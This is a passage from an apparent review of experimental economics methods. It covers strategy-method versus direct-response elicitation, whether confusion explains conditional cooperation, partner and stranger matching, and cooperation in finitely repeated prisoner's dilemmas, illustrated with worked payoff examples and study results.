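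Counting verdicts gives a small study as much weight as a large one, and a small study often finds no significant difference even where one exists. Punishment looks like a real exception to the general agreement. Brandts and Charness found five studies with data on punishing or rejecting, and all five showed more of it under direct response. Four of them allow a comparison of rates:

| What the player reacted to | Punished or rejected, direct response | Punished or rejected, strategy method |
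|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable choice after a misleading message | 56% | 28% |
| Unfavourable choice after an honest message | 27% | 12% |
| Selfish choice, cheap to punish | 42% | 0% |
| Unequal split in small ultimatum games | 44% | 30% |
| Offer of 3 out of 10 in an ultimatum game | almost 90% | about 50% |

In the fifth study, cooperators punished defectors nearly twice as heavily under direct response as under the strategy method. If the two methods were equivalent, all five results would point in this direction by chance one time in 32. The obvious explanation is that a real insult provokes more anger than an imagined one.

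Chen and Schonger (2023), in *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method II*, found the opposite in ultimatum games. They had 78 online pairs split 50 cents, without telling proposers which method the responder would use. Responders accepted about 92% of offers under direct response and 71% under the strategy method. In a laboratory experiment with 418 people in Magdeburg, the gap was 18 percentage points in the same direction. It rose to 27 points when the instructions called the players "dictator" and "subject" instead of proposer and responder. Responders who named a cutoff behaved much like those who judged each possible offer.

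Their duty example predicts more refusals in advance than in reality, but the laboratory figures need some caution. The strategy-method data contain replies to every possible offer, while the direct-response data contain replies only to offers that someone made. The 18-point gap therefore depends on how well a statistical model adjusts for the size of the offer. Without the adjustment, the gap is 12 points.

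A much larger experiment found little sign of either pattern. *Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026) reports on more than 8,000 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who played a sequential prisoner's dilemma and a small ultimatum game with two options at each move and neutral wording. Each person faced only one of the two methods, and the researchers also varied the information people received about first movers' choices. Under the strategy method, second movers were as likely to reward cooperation and to reject unfair offers as under direct response, but fewer rewarded defection or rejected fair offers. The researchers interpret this difference as a reduction in mistakes.

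That experiment probably deserves the most weight for simple two-move games, since a sample of 8,000 would show even a modest difference. It does not show whether anger matters more when the stakes are higher or the insult is worse. The interpretation is also open to question, because someone who cooperates after defection may be generous rather than mistaken, and a player who sees both cases side by side may think she is supposed to answer them differently.

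Researchers who only want to know whether a treatment changes behaviour can use a method that shifts the overall level of punishment, as long as the shift is the same in both treatments. Brandts and Charness knew of one treatment effect that appeared only under direct response and none that appeared only under the strategy method, so they suggested that the strategy method may understate effects but not produce false ones. Chen and Schonger's change of wording is a possible counterexample. It slightly raised acceptance under direct response and slightly lowered it under the strategy method, although the evidence for that reversal is weak. They recommend a pilot study with both methods before a researcher relies on the cheaper strategy method.

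### Do conditional cooperators understand the game?

Agreement between the two methods does not rule out misunderstanding, because a person who has misread the game will make the same mistake in a plan and in a real choice. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, tested for this by having each participant fill in the contribution table for a group whose other three members were computers that contributed at random. The instructions explained this. No other person could benefit from a participant's contributions, so anyone who understood the game should have written 0 throughout, whether selfish or kind.

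When playing with computers, half of the participants (36 people) were conditional cooperators and 21% (15 people) were free riders, according to figures ZME Science quotes from the paper. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* notes that these proportions closely match those Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr had found among people playing with people. Burton-Chellew and colleagues also found that people's behaviour towards computers correlated with their behaviour towards humans, and that those who misunderstood the game cooperated more. Standard control questions did not guarantee understanding. In Oxford University's *New experiments challenge economic game assumptions*, Burton-Chellew said that many conditional cooperators seemed to believe generosity would earn them money.

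*The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) cites evidence that many participants mistake the public goods game for something like a stag hunt, where the best choice depends on what others do. A selfish person who made that mistake would enter higher contributions in the rows of the table where others contribute more, just as a fair-minded person would, so researchers can't tell from the table whether a participant cares about fairness or misunderstood the game.

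The 2022 paper repeated the computer test at the University of Lausanne with 845 people, each of whom filled in the table once for a group of humans and once for a group with three computers. Before the computer game they had to click a button confirming that they understood they were playing only with the computer.

| | With humans | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Average entry in the table (0 to 20) | 6.8 | 6.0 |
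| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Matched the group average in every row | 10% | 8% |
| Free riders | 10% | 17% |

Contributions to computers were 89% as large as contributions to humans. Among participants, 65% cooperated conditionally with both, 9% gave nothing to either, and 7% cooperated conditionally with humans and gave nothing to computers. Only this last group behaved exactly as conditional cooperators who understood the game should. That is a strict standard, since giving one token in one row of the computer table is enough to fail it. However, the averages are consistent with a similar conclusion, because if motives simply add up, concern for the other players accounts for about 0.8 of the 6.8 tokens.

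At least 62% of participants were conditional cooperators with computers whichever game they saw first, so copying the first table into the second doesn't explain the result. Carelessness is another possible explanation, because mistakes cost participants little. A token was worth at most 0.05 Swiss francs, so a pointless contribution of 10 tokens cost no more than 0.30 francs, and only if that row counted. But when the researchers filled the whole table with zeros in advance for 64 participants, 70% changed them, which a careless person would not have done. Another 64 participants started with 20 in every row, and only one of them changed every row to zero in the computer game. The starting numbers clearly influenced people, but they don't explain why so many chose a rising pattern.

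Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, tried to remove the confusion through training. Participants received feedback on ten control questions and had to answer them all correctly before continuing. Wang and colleagues then asked them how much a player should contribute to maximise her own earnings in a one-shot game if the others gave 30 in total. Only 2.5% of people in the first experiment and 4% in the second failed to give the correct answer, 0. Participants contributed more when playing with humans than with computers, and the mix of contributor types also differed significantly. Wang and colleagues concluded that social preferences, not confusion, drive contributions among humans, and that people who contribute when playing with computers are probably following social norms.

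The two sets of findings conflict less than the titles suggest. The Lausanne participants also gave significantly more to humans than to computers, and their mix of types also differed significantly. Both papers report substantial contributions to computers. The disagreement is mainly about what those contributions mean, and two letters to the journal challenged Wang and colleagues on this point.

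Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, pointed to a result from the second experiment, in which Wang and colleagues had also asked the comprehension question from 2016. The question was whether the amount a player should contribute to maximise her earnings depends on what the others contribute. It does not, but 74% answered wrongly after passing the quiz. Wang and colleagues had argued that the question was not directly relevant to misunderstanding the game. Strømland and colleagues replied that someone who understands the game should answer both the 2016 question and the newer one correctly, and that the 2016 question also identifies people who think their choice can influence the others within the same round.

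The older question may overstate confusion somewhat, because a player's earnings do depend on what the others contribute, and a hurried reader might answer yes on that basis. But a person can also learn to write 0 for one worked case without seeing that 0 is always the answer. The 4% and the 74% come from the same participants, so the measured share of confused people depends heavily on how a researcher asks.

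Wang and colleagues found no significant link between wrong answers and types, but Strømland and colleagues also objected that a study of 72 people was unlikely to detect one. They also cited a study of 2,042 people by Toke Fosgaard, Lars Hansen and Erik Wengström. About 40% of the people in that study failed a question similar to Wang and colleagues', also asked after a quiz, and confused and unconfused people differed substantially in type.

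Two of that study's researchers, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), wrote the other letter, *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*. They objected that Wang and colleagues credited their training with reducing confusion but had no comparison group with fewer questions and less feedback. They recommended a test with several questions and payment for correct answers, covering both which choice earns the player most and which earns the group most. In their own data, people made mistakes about both, and the share who did so changed substantially when the instructions described the game as taking from a common pot instead of giving to one.

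Wang and colleagues answered the letters in *Reply to Strømland et al* and *Reply to Fosgaard and Wengström*, both from 2024. In the full titles, they argue that researchers should minimise confusion in these experiments rather than use it to explain cooperation. But reducing confusion in new experiments would not show how much it contributed to the earlier estimates of 50% or 60% conditional cooperators.

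### What a computer partner and a quiz change

People playing with a computer have no reason to care about their partner's earnings, so they can't be contributing out of generosity, reciprocity or guilt about earning more. The rest of the experiment stays the same, including the table, whose 21 rows may suggest that the numbers ought to rise. Anything people still contribute must therefore come from something other than concern for the other players.

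Confusion is one possible reason people contribute when playing with computers, but not the only one. People who habitually match what others give may do so without asking who benefits, and Wang and colleagues make a similar argument when they appeal to social norms. The Lausanne paper replies that habit would not support the usual reading of the table. If a habit makes people contribute to computers, the same habit may be at work in a one-shot game with strangers, and the experiment would not be measuring a considered wish for fair outcomes there either. Participants may also doubt that they are playing with computers, although the laboratory forbids deception and tells them so. The paper replies that others may equally doubt they are playing with humans.

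Houser and Kurzban observed in *Revisiting kindness and confusion in public goods experiments* (2002) that giving tokens to a computer lowers the total payout, so a participant might give in order to help the experimenter, or future participants paid from the same budget. Probably few people reason this way, but replacing human partners with computers isn't enough to rule it out.

Participants' beliefs about a computer partner also affect how they play. In *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma*, first movers in a prisoner's dilemma cooperated about as often with a computer as with a human, but defected 16% more often against a roulette. Participants had no information about how the computer chose, so they may have thought it could learn from their moves. Experimenters should therefore explain exactly how a computer partner decides. The Lausanne instructions explained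 that each virtual player would choose at random and independently, and people still contributed.

A quiz that participants must answer correctly to continue may teach them the game, but ten questions about which choice pays most also keep drawing attention to the player's own earnings, and some participants may conclude that the experimenter wants them to maximise those. A fall in contributions after such a quiz could come from better understanding or from this perceived hint. People can also pass by trial and error, especially with feedback. Online, those who are struggling can leave, and the remaining sample would then understand the game better on average even if the quiz had taught nobody anything.

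A researcher can measure these effects by randomly assigning people to a short or long quiz, and within each group to human or computer partners. If the long quiz removes confusion, it should reduce contributions to computers but not the part of contributions to humans that reflects concern for them. If it makes people think mainly of their own money, contributions to humans should fall by more than contributions to computers. Paid questions after the game about which choice is best for the player and which is best for the group would show who had understood, without giving hints beforehand.

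## Playing a one-shot game many times with new partners

Practice, like quizzes, can reduce confusion. But repeating a game with the same partner also gives selfish players a reason to cooperate. Researchers who want players to gain experience while keeping the incentives of a one-shot game therefore change the partners after every round.

### Partners, strangers and perfect strangers

In partners matching, the same people play together in every round. In strangers matching, the experimenter shuffles everyone into new pairs or groups each round, and people may meet again by chance. In perfect strangers matching, the experimenter arranges the groupings so that no two people meet twice.

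How often strangers meet again depends on the size of the pool. In a pool of four, each player has three possible partners, so the chance of getting the same one in the next round is 1/3. These are the figures for ten rounds of a two-player game:

| Matching | Chance of the same partner next round | Chance of meeting the round-1 partner again by round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random, pool of 4 | 1/3 | 97% |
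| Random, pool of 6 | 1/5 | 87% |
| Random, pool of 20 | 1/19 | 39% |
| Perfect strangers | 0 | 0 |

Even with perfect strangers matching, a player's choice can affect how later partners treat that player. Suppose Anna defects against Dev in round 1, Dev reacts by defecting against Cara in round 2, and Cara reacts by defecting against Anna in round 3. Anna has met nobody twice, but her defection against Dev has still led Cara to defect against her.

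To prevent this, the experimenter can split the players into two equal groups and rotate one past the other. With three people on each side, the schedule looks like this:

| Round | Anna plays | Ben plays | Cara plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dev | Eve | Finn |
| 2 | Eve | Finn | Dev |
| 3 | Finn | Dev | Eve |

If Anna defects against Dev in round 1, that may change how Dev plays with Cara in round 2, and in turn how Cara plays with Eve in round 3. But Anna has already played Eve, and her partner in round 3 is Finn, who met Cara and Ben before Anna's defection could have affected either of them.

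Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996), in *Cooperation without Reputation*, used rotation to study one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. Kamecke (1997), in *Rotations*, proved that rotation is an efficient way to ensure that a rational player should treat each round as a separate game. However, rotation limits the length of the experiment. Twenty people in a two-sided rotation can play only 10 rounds, whereas they could play 19 if the only requirement were that no pair meet twice. When more people play each game together, they run out of new partners sooner. Someone in a group of four meets three new people each round, so 20 people can play at most six rounds as perfect strangers.

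Rotating partners stops a player's choice from affecting how later partners treat that player, but the choice still affects other people in the session, so their later choices are not independent observations.

### How one defection can spread

In 1992 Michihiro Kandori showed that even selfish strangers who meet at random can sustain cooperation, provided the game has no known last round. Suppose each player cooperates until meeting a defector and defects against everyone from then on. One defection then spreads through the pool until nobody cooperates. Fear of this collapse can deter a selfish player from defecting, even though nobody would find out who started it.

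Duffy and Ochs (2008), in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, tested whether people behave this way. Players earned 20 cents each if both cooperated and 10 cents each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 30 cents and the other player earned nothing. After every round there was a 90% chance of another.

A pool of four is small enough to work through by hand. If everyone always cooperates, each player can expect ten rounds at 20 cents, or 200 cents. Suppose Anna defects instead and never stops. She earns 30 cents in the first round, and now two people are defecting, Anna and her victim. In the next round she meets the victim again with probability 1/3, both earn 10, and the defection spreads no further. With probability 2/3 she meets someone who still cooperates and earns 30, while her victim defects against the fourth player. From then on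 everyone defects, which is worth 100 cents. If V is what Anna can expect from the second round onward, then

V = 1/3 × (10 + 0.9V) + 2/3 × (30 + 0.9 × 100),

so V is about 119. Her total is 30 + 0.9 × 119, or about 137 cents, well below 200.

The threat must also be credible: a player who has just met her first defector must earn more by defecting than by continuing to cooperate to slow the spread. In a large pool with few defectors, she might well prefer to keep cooperating. Duffy and Ochs calculated that both conditions hold with their payoffs for every even-sized pool up to 30 people. Glenn Ellison added in 1994 that players could use a random signal visible to everyone to decide when to stop punishing and start cooperating again.

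Strangers matching can make it hard to study one-shot behaviour, because a player who cooperates with a stranger may be generous, or may be selfish and afraid of starting a collapse of cooperation. Most such experiments announce the last round in advance, and Kandori's result doesn't cover those. But even then, a selfish player may cooperate in the early rounds if she thinks some others will reciprocate, as also happens in fixed pairs with a known last round.

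### Do strangers cooperate to avoid a collapse?

Duffy and Ochs found no sign of a cooperative norm among strangers. In sessions of 14 people, players who kept the same partner for a whole supergame cooperated 55% of the time, and players who changed partners every round cooperated 7.5% of the time. The two groups had cooperated at similar rates in the first round, 48% and 43%. Pools of six gave similar results, with 50% cooperation in fixed pairs and 15% in random ones. Cooperation dropped immediately in sessions that switched from fixed to random pairs halfway through, and it rose in sessions that switched from random to fixed pairs.

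In three further sessions, players were first asked how many of the other 13 people would have to cooperate before they would too. Of 42 players, 28 named a number, typically around eight, and the other 14 said they would never cooperate. The 28 then cooperated in only 6.5% of the rounds with random partners. Many of them were probably willing to cooperate but did not expect enough others to.

People can respond to the threat of contagion when they are sure it is real. In *Group Size and Cooperation among Strangers*, Duffy and Xie (2016) had each participant play in a population with 11 robots and explained that the robots would cooperate until they met a defector, then defect until the end of the supergame. Some participants played in random pairs and others in random groups of six, where a defection reaches more robots at once. Duffy and Xie chose the payoffs so that a selfish player should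 avoid starting a collapse of cooperation in groups of six but not in pairs. Participants cooperated 80% of the time in groups of six and 36% in pairs. There were only 22 participants, but the difference is large. Using robots also removed the strategic uncertainty that Duffy and Ochs's players faced, since they couldn't know whether the strangers in the room would react to a defection by defecting.

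### How large the pool needs to be

In *Perfect and Imperfect Strangers in Social Dilemmas*, Ghidoni, Cleave and Suetens (2018) tested whether the chance of meeting again matters in an ordinary experiment with a known last round. Participants played a prisoner's dilemma ten times, in random pools of four or six people or in a two-sided rotation of 20. They cooperated 30% of the time in the pools of four, 16% in the pools of six and 18% in the rotation.

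Ghidoni and colleagues estimate that pools of four raised cooperation by about 15 percentage points. The difference was about 20 points in round 1, before players had any experience to react to, so they must have anticipated meeting again. It had largely disappeared by round 10, as expected if people were cooperating to protect their payoffs in later rounds.

The instructions for the rotation also told players that their choices could not affect how later partners behaved, which might have discouraged cooperation by itself. But players in pools of six cooperated just as little, and the experimenters could not truthfully have told them the same thing.

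Ghidoni and colleagues also compared 23 treatments from 14 published public goods experiments with strangers matching. Where the chance of meeting a given group member again in the next round was above 0.2, people contributed about 14 percentage points more of their money over the whole game. This evidence is weaker than that from their own experiment because the published experiments differed in many other ways. Still, differences in the chance of meeting again might explain some disagreements in the literature. Camera and Casari found that anonymous strangers can sustain cooperation when their interaction has no fixed end, and Ghidoni and colleagues point out that people in that study were more likely to meet again than those in Duffy and Ochs's study.

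*Testing Static Game Theory with Dynamic Experiments* (Botelho, Harrison and colleagues, 2005) compared random and perfect strangers in a two-person public goods game. The 180 students played ten rounds, either as random strangers in pools of 6 to 16 people or as perfect strangers in sessions of 24 to 26. Perfect strangers were an estimated 30 percentage points more likely than random strangers to contribute nothing (p = 0.055). Among students who did contribute, the type of matching had no significant effect on the amount.

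The 30-point estimate overstates the difference in practice because the statistical model also includes a separate effect for the size of the random pool. Each extra person in the pool makes a player 2.4 points less likely to contribute (p = 0.119). Together, the two estimates imply a gap of about 16 points between perfect strangers and a random pool of six, and almost no gap once the pool reaches 12. Botelho and colleagues estimated that a random pool would need 17 people to match perfect strangers. The model also treats people in the same session as independent of each other, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are. Still, the results agree with Ghidoni and colleagues' finding that small pools are the main problem.

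### Andreoni's comparison and the surprise restart

Contributions to a public good usually fall over repeated rounds, and in the 1980s economists had two main explanations. One was that people learn that contributing loses them money. The other was that selfish players know this from the start, but contribute early to keep others contributing and stop as the end approaches. To separate the two, Andreoni (1988), in *Why Free Ride?*, compared partners, who stayed in the same group, with strangers, who were regrouped each round. Both could learn, but strangers had little reason to contribute strategically, so partners should contribute more if strategy mattered.

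Participants played in groups of five, for ten rounds, with 50 tokens per round. A token was worth one cent to a player who kept it and half a cent to each of the five members if she contributed it. The 30 partners stayed in the same groups, and the experimenter shuffled the 40 strangers in pools of 20. The result was the opposite of the prediction:

| | Partners | Strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution, round 1 | 24.1 tokens | 25.4 tokens |
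| Average contribution, round 10 | 5.8 tokens | 12.2 tokens |
| Average contribution, all rounds | 16.6 tokens | 20.7 tokens |
| Contributed nothing in round 10 | 70% | 42.5% |

Strangers gave more in every round. Their instructions stated that they were very unlikely to share a group with anyone more than once, and that no members of their new group would have been in the same group before. Neither statement could be true with groups of five drawn from a pool of 20. Any five people drawn from the four previous groups must include two who have just played together, and any two strangers had about a two in three chance of sharing a group at least twice in ten rounds. If the strangers believed the instructions, they thought they were closer to one-shot play than they were.

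Andreoni also tested for learning. In the second of the two runs, the experimenter told participants after round 10 that they had finished early and would play another ten rounds. Someone who has learned that contributing costs her money should not forget it because of an announcement. Partners nevertheless returned almost exactly to their round 1 contributions. Strangers' contributions rose from 9.9 tokens to 14.5, then fell to 5.3 two rounds later. The experimenter ended the game after three of the ten extra rounds because the budget had run out, a deception that Andreoni advised others to avoid.

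The restart effect is strong evidence against the idea that contributions fall only because people learn what pays. It is weaker evidence against strategic play, because a restart gives partners more rounds together and so a new reason to contribute. Andreoni suggested that partners might instead have been trying to re-establish a norm of giving. Duffy and Ochs saw a similar jump in cooperation at the start of many of their supergames, even with random pairs, and traced it to a few people who kept trying to get cooperation going. With random pairs, the jumps shrank as these people gave up.

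Confusion may also help cause the restart effect. Burton-Chellew (2022), in *The restart effect in social dilemmas shows humans are self-interested not altruistic*, attributed it to selfish people with mistaken beliefs about the payoffs, based on how participants played with computers programmed to replicate human decisions. A person who thinks that her contributions will pay off as long as others contribute too has a reason to try again after a restart.

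### Replications that disagree

Andreoni and Croson (2008) reviewed 13 comparisons in *Partners versus Strangers*. Strangers gave more in four, partners gave more in five, and there was no difference in the other four. Croson's replication was the closest to Andreoni's experiment, with groups of four instead of five. In it, partners gave more than strangers, although the restart again affected partners more.

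Some of these disagreements are probably due to chance. Andreoni's statistical test treated every contribution as independent, but the data came from six groups of partners and two pools of strangers. When Botelho and colleagues reanalysed the contributions with a method that allows one person's choices to be related to each other, they found no significant overall difference between partners and strangers. The two differed only in the last round, when strangers were 17 percentage points more likely to contribute something. Botelho and colleagues also disputed how Andreoni and Croson had classified some of the other studies.

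In the experiment with the most independent groups, partners contributed more than strangers. Keser and van Winden ran six separate pools of 20 strangers and ten groups of four partners for 25 rounds in *Conditional Cooperation and Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods*. Partners gave 4.5 of their 10 tokens on average and strangers gave 1.9. Partners gave more from the first round, and their contributions stayed fairly high until dropping near the end, while strangers' contributions declined steadily. One in five strangers never gave anything, compared with one of the 40 partners.

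Andreoni and Croson offered a different explanation for the conflicting results. They cited work by Thomas Palfrey and Jeffrey Prisbrey, who estimated how much people enjoy giving. Partners and strangers seemed to enjoy it equally, but strangers' choices were more erratic. If shuffling only adds noise, small experiments could easily find a difference in either direction. But Keser and van Winden's data do not support this, because contributions varied no more within their pools of strangers than within their groups of partners.

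### What a gap between partners and strangers means

Partners may cooperate more than strangers because they care about their reputation. But partners and strangers also have different experiences, and this alone can make their cooperation rates differ.

Suppose half of all players always defect in the prisoner's dilemma. The other half cooperate in round 1 and afterwards copy whatever their last partner did. With partners matching, a quarter of the pairs contain two copiers, who cooperate throughout. In the other pairs everyone is defecting by round 2, so cooperation falls from 50% to 25% and stays there. With strangers matching in a large pool, copiers who meet a defector then defect against their next partner, so cooperation halves every round and is down to about 3% by round 5. A researcher who compared the two treatments in round 5 would see 25% against 3% and might conclude that partners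 were protecting their reputations, even though nobody in this example thinks about the future.

Keser and van Winden's groups of partners diverged in roughly this way. Average contributions differed far more between groups of partners than between pools of strangers, and groups that began generously usually remained generous. Partners learn about particular people, while strangers learn how people in the pool behave on average, so falling contributions among strangers may mean that they have understood the payoffs or stopped expecting others to contribute.

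The first round avoids these problems because nobody has any experience yet. A gap between fixed partners and strangers in that round, as in Keser and van Winden's experiment, must come from what players expect. But it doesn't show that they are all protecting their reputations, because a conditional cooperator who gives no thought to later rounds may cooperate more with a fixed partner if she expects fixed partners to be more cooperative. Asking players for their expectations would help to separate the two explanations.

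Comparing random pools of different sizes removes part of the difference in experience, since everyone changes partners and only the chance of meeting again varies. Pools of four can still come to behave differently from one another over time, much as pairs do. The 20-point gap that Ghidoni and colleagues found in round 1 is therefore better evidence that players look ahead than the smaller gap over all ten rounds.

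## Repeated games with a known last round

Partners matching can give even selfish players a reason to cooperate, but if both know which round is the last, backward induction predicts that they will defect from the start.

### Backward induction and a small doubt

Each step back from the last round requires the players to know more about each other. In a ten-round game, Anna defects in round 9 because she knows that Ben will defect in round 10 whatever she does. To defect in round 8, she must also know that Ben knows she will defect in round 10 whatever he does. By the first round, the argument requires nine layers of such knowledge.

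*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that a small doubt can undo this reasoning even if both players are in fact selfish. In its main model, one player thinks there is a small chance that the other is committed to tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's previous move.

Suppose Anna and Ben play ten rounds of the standard matrix, and Anna thinks there is a 10% chance that Ben plays tit-for-tat and a 90% chance that he always defects. If she always defects, she earns 275 points against tit-for-tat and 250 against a defector, or 252.5 on average. If she cooperates until he defects and then always defects, she earns 400 against tit-for-tat and 237 against a defector, or 253.3 on average. Cooperating earns slightly more because she loses 13 points once if Ben always defects, but gains 15 points in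 almost every round if he plays tit-for-tat.

A selfish Ben now has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat. If he defects while Anna is cooperating, she learns that he is selfish, backward induction applies, and both defect for the rest of the game. He gains 10 points at once and loses 15 in every later round, so he should wait until few rounds are left. Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit that depends on the payoffs and the size of the doubt but not on the length of the game. With the standard matrix and a 10% doubt, their formula implies that a selfish Ben imitates tit-for-tat for certain while more than 70 rounds remain. The limit is loose, so cooperation is possible in a ten-round game but the proof does not guarantee it.

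Doubt about the length of the game can have a similar effect. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation becomes possible if the number of rounds is almost, but not quite, common knowledge (both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on). An experimenter who wants to test backward induction should therefore announce the number of rounds to all players together.

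*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Andreoni and Miller, 1993) tested the 1982 model by varying how likely participants were to meet a reciprocator. Participants played 20 ten-round games, and in one treatment they had a 50% chance of facing a computer that played tit-for-tat. They cooperated more in that treatment than in one where they were almost certain to face a person, as the model predicts.

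### How best responses move defection earlier

A player with a threshold strategy cooperates until a chosen round or until her partner defects, whichever comes first, and then defects for the rest of the game. The table shows what a player earns over four rounds of the standard matrix. A threshold of 1 means always defecting, and "never" means never being the first to defect. The best reply to each partner is in bold.

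| Your threshold | Partner: 1 | Partner: 2 | Partner: 3 | Partner: 4 | Partner: never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **100** | **125** | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| 2 | 87 | 115 | **140** | 140 | 140 |
| 3 | 87 | 102 | 130 | **155** | 155 |
| 4 | 87 | 102 | 117 | 145 | **170** |
| Never | 87 | 102 | 117 | 132 | 160 |

Against a partner who never defects first, it is best to defect in round 4 only. If the partner also plans to defect in round 4, it is best to start defecting in round 3, and so on until both players always defect. At each step, the player who starts defecting a round earlier gains 10 points, but once her partner does the same, both are 15 points worse off than before the step.

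This process starts with the option to defect only in the last round. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) analyses players who lack that option because their probability of following a cooperative rule must be the same in every round. Under the paper's condition, full cooperation is an equilibrium with the standard matrix in any game of three or more rounds.

### Why longer games start more cooperatively

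Early experiments gave conflicting evidence on whether people learn to defect earlier in the game. Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker reported in 1986 that the round in which participants intended to defect fell from 9.2 to 7.4 between the 13th and 25th ten-round games. In Andreoni and Miller's data, the average first defection rose from round 1.5 in the first game to round 5.5 in the last.

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed the raw data of five experiments with 340 participants and then ran their own experiment with 212 students. (One of the five, by Pedro Dal Bó, used games of known length as a control for games that end at random.)

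People generally cooperate more in the first round of longer games. Many researchers had attributed this to the difficulty of reasoning backward through many rounds. Longer games also lower how confident a player must be that her partner will reciprocate for cooperation to be worthwhile. In the four-round table, a player who never defects first earns 35 points more than one who always defects if her partner reciprocates, and 13 less if her partner always defects. She therefore needs to be at least 13/48, or 27%, sure that her partner will reciprocate. With eight rounds, the possible gain rises to 95 points and the possible loss is still 13, so she needs to be only 12% sure. In the pooled data, this required confidence predicted first-round cooperation and accounted for much of the effect of game length.

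Embrey and colleagues designed their own experiment to separate the two explanations. Each player earned 51 points for mutual cooperation and 39 for mutual defection. In the easy version, a player who defected against a cooperator earned 63 and the cooperator earned 22. In the difficult version, these payoffs were 87 and 5. Participants played 20 or 30 supergames of four or eight rounds, with a new random partner for each supergame.

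| Payoffs and length | Confidence required | First-round cooperation, supergames 1–15 | First-round cooperation, supergames 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% |

Players need the same confidence in their partner to cooperate in the difficult eight-round game as in the easy four-round game, but backward induction takes twice as many steps in the longer one. First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between the two games, so Embrey and colleagues conclude that length matters mainly because it makes cooperation more valuable. However, each treatment had only three sessions, and the gap in the later supergames was 12 points, so length may have some additional effect.

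### How slowly cooperation unravels

Embrey and colleagues traced the earlier disagreement to two kinds of learning that happen at once. At first many participants switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting, but with practice they settle on threshold strategies, which makes early defections rarer. In the easy eight-round treatment, these strategies fitted 57% of play in the first supergame and 89% in the last. Meanwhile, participants who already use thresholds start defecting earlier. In the same treatment, the average first defection was at round 5.3 in both halves of the experiment, but among pairs that got past the first round, the most common round of first defection moved one round earlier for every ten supergames.

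Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel's *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* reviews earlier evidence of how people make this adjustment. Kagel and McGee (2016) had people play in teams of two and recorded their discussions. The teams tried to guess when their opponents would defect so that they could defect one round earlier, but did not consider that their opponents might be doing the same. They were repeating a single step in the table as they gained experience, rather than using backward induction from the last round to the first.

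To see how cooperation might change with more experience, Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each participant and simulated 1,000 supergames. In the easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation was falling slowly but still above 80% at the end. In the other three treatments, it soon fell below 10%. Payoffs explained this difference better than differences between participants did. When they simulated participants from the easy eight-round game playing with the difficult payoffs, cooperation dropped below 10% in fewer than 50 supergames.

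### A month of ten-round games

Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017), in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, observed people for much longer. They recruited 113 people online to play 20 ten-round games a day on 20 consecutive weekdays. The 94 who finished played about 375 games each and earned $107 on average. In each round, each player earned 5 points if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 7 and the cooperator earned 1.

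For several days the first defection came earlier and earlier, as in Embrey and colleagues' experiment. From about day 7, its timing no longer changed significantly from day to day. By then, in at least 80% of their games, 36 players (almost 40%) cooperated through the last round unless their partner defected first. These players earned significantly less than the others every day from the second day on. In an exit survey, 38 players, including 33 of these 36, said they had deliberately resisted defecting first. A one-day experiment would have overestimated the number of such cooperators, because many others started the same way and gave up later.

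A large enough group of persistent cooperators can stop selfish players from drifting toward earlier defection. Suppose 40% of partners never defect first and the other 60% all start defecting in round 7. A player who starts defecting in round 6 earns 44 points against everyone. A player who waits until round 10 earns 52 against the cooperators and 40 against the rest, or 44.8 on average, so waiting is better. Without the persistent cooperators, waiting would earn only 40, and the player would do better to start in round 6.

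Mao and colleagues simulated a population with 40% persistent cooperators, and cooperation stayed stable for 4,000 games. In their model, cooperation unravels back to the first round only if fewer than about 10% of players are persistent cooperators.

### Do the two studies conflict?

The data from the two experiments are compatible. Embrey and colleagues' participants played at most 30 supergames. Mao and colleagues' players completed that many in a day and a half, when cooperation in their final rounds was still falling. Their online games were also more favourable to cooperation, because a player needed to be only 11% sure that her partner would reciprocate for cooperation to be worthwhile, compared with 19% in Embrey and colleagues' easy eight-round treatment.

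The two papers disagree about the long run. Mao and colleagues predict that cooperation can last indefinitely, while Embrey and colleagues' simulations show a slow decline, which they say might eventually stop. Part of the stability that Mao and colleagues predict is built in, because their persistent cooperators never change strategy. In Embrey and colleagues' model, nearly everyone keeps learning, and removing the most cooperative participants speeds up the decline only a little.

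A two-week plateau cannot show whether cooperation will last. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, ran simulations in which cooperation seemed to settle for long periods before eventually dying out. However, 36 people kept cooperating for weeks at a cost to themselves, which is direct evidence that not everyone learns to defect.

Breaks between sessions may also have helped sustain cooperation. Cooperation in rounds 9 and 10 was 14 to 17 percentage points higher in the first game of a day than in the last game of the day before. Each player met the same anonymous partners about seven or eight times over the month, so some may have cooperated to keep the pool cooperative, as in the contagion argument for strangers.

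### When players can switch at any moment

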